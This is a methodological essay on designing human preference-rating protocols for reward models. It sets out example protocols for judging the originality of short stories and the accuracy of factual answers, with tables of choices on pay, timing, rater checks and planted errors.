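To detect echoing, a designer can ask for a short reason on some pairs and classify the answers. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI judge literary style, has separate categories for clarity and for originality or conventionality. Its coders may assign a category only if they can point to a supporting phrase in the reason. A designer could be stricter and require a detail from the text being judged, such as "the lighthouse turns out to be alive", because "the idea is original" could describe any story.

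Agreement between raters may drop slightly without anything being wrong, because people differ more about originality than about errors. If raters also contradict themselves more often, that is a bad sign, since differences in taste alone wouldn't cause it.

During the main collection, a small group of raters should stay on the old protocol. All raters may tire of chatbot prose, and without this group the designer could mistake that change for a lasting effect of the new instructions. Slow changes are hard to see from week to week because a typicality rate based on 1,000 judgments has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or more than four after accounting for the design effect of 50 pairs per rater. The analyst should therefore combine several weeks of data before concluding that an effect has faded.

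### An example protocol for short stories

Both example protocols are ready for a pilot, but nobody has tested either as a whole. In the tables, "evidence" means that research supports a choice at least indirectly, and "judgment" means that the choice is a reasonable guess. Raters of short stories would read these instructions:

> Your answers will help train a model that writes stories. Give your own opinion, not the one you think the company or other people would want.
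>
> 1. Read both stories to the end.
> 2. Rule out a story if it ignores part of the prompt or does not make sense. Strange events are fine if the story holds together.
> 3. If both stories pass, which one has a main idea that fewer people would have thought of? Ignore unusual vocabulary.
> 4. Which story is better written?
> 5. Name the part of the story that decided your answer to question 3.

The opening lines follow *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which told more than 3,600 raters in five countries to ignore what the company or others might value. The interface shows one question at a time, as in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative responses. That study allowed ties only when raters could find no stable, explainable winner. It also gave them a separate button to report problems such as missing text, so that they wouldn't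 mark those cases as ties.

| Element | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Two stories of about 500 words and similar length, written at ordinary temperature | Evidence on length and temperature |
| Question about ideas | Originality as the only criterion, after a check that both stories make sense | Evidence from short ideas for the single criterion, judgment for the check |
| Question about writing | Asked separately, to train a second reward model | Judgment |
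| Task framing | Raters give their own opinion | Judgment |
| Display | Side by side in random positions, with the first lines of four other stories below | Evidence for random positions, judgment for the first lines |
| Time | Own pace, with a minimum of 100 seconds and a limit of 15 minutes | Judgment |
| Pay | $1.89 per pair, or $20 an hour at 340 seconds per pair | Judgment |
| Workload | At most 20 pairs a day and 50 in total | Judgment, prompted by reports of fatigue |
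| Raters per pair | Three, or five if the first three disagree | Evidence that close pairs need more raters, judgment for the numbers |
| Checks per rater | Four repeats, two of them with positions swapped, five pairs with an incoherent story, and three questions about endings | Evidence for repeats, judgment for the rest |

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of text and speech. A single rater favored the same response as the whole panel on 76% to 78% of prompts when AI ratings of the two responses were far apart, but on only about half when those ratings were close.

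In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before they could start. For stories, such a test could select raters who share the designer's taste, so the practice pairs should test only whether raters can recognise a story that doesn't make sense.

The pilot would compare this protocol with asking "Which story is better?" The new protocol succeeds if raters choose stories with more unusual ideas and still reject incoherent ones. Even then, the typicality rate may hardly change, because an unusual idea can be written in predictable prose.

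### An example protocol for factual answers

The protocol for factual answers gives originality no weight and tries to keep smooth prose from hiding errors:

> Compare the marked claims in each answer with the source passages beside them, and label each claim correct, wrong or unsupported. Choose the answer with fewer important errors. Good writing does not make up for a wrong claim. If both answers are equally correct, choose the one that answers more of the question. If they are still equal, choose the one that is easier to follow, or mark a tie. Do not prefer an answer because it is original or sounds familiar.

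Many protocols leave such criteria open and let the reward model infer them from raters' choices, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). It warns that even experts sometimes judge citations by shortcuts, and suggests clear criteria and tools that show raters the relevant passages. But if a tool shows the wrong passage, every rater may make the same mistake, and high agreement will hide it.

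| Element | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Two answers to a question that reliable sources can settle, with identical formatting | Judgment |
| Claims | Staff mark the three most important claims in each answer | Judgment |
| Order of criteria | Errors, then completeness, then clarity | Judgment |
| Display | Side by side in random positions, with source passages | Evidence that comparison can expose errors, judgment for the passages |
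| Time | No maximum; two minutes for checking on top of expected reading time | Judgment |
| Pay | By the hour, without a quota per pair | Judgment |
| Practice | 20 pairs, with at least 80% correct before paid work begins | Judgment, following existing practice |
| Raters per pair | Two, and a third if they disagree | Judgment |
| Checks | Planted errors in 10% of pairs, and repeats in 5% | Evidence for repeats, judgment for both shares |

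The practice test suits factual answers better than stories because factual answers can be checked against a standard. Raters who fail can see which claim they got wrong and try again with new pairs.

The typicality rate is a poor target here because even a good protocol for factual answers can have a rate well above 50%. The planted errors are more informative, provided that half are in the smoother answer and half in the more awkward one. Suppose raters reject the wrong answer 90% of the time when it is awkward and 75% of the time when it is smooth. The 15-point gap measures how much smooth writing misleads them. The protocol works if the gap shrinks because raters catch more errors in smooth answers, not because they miss more in awkward ones.
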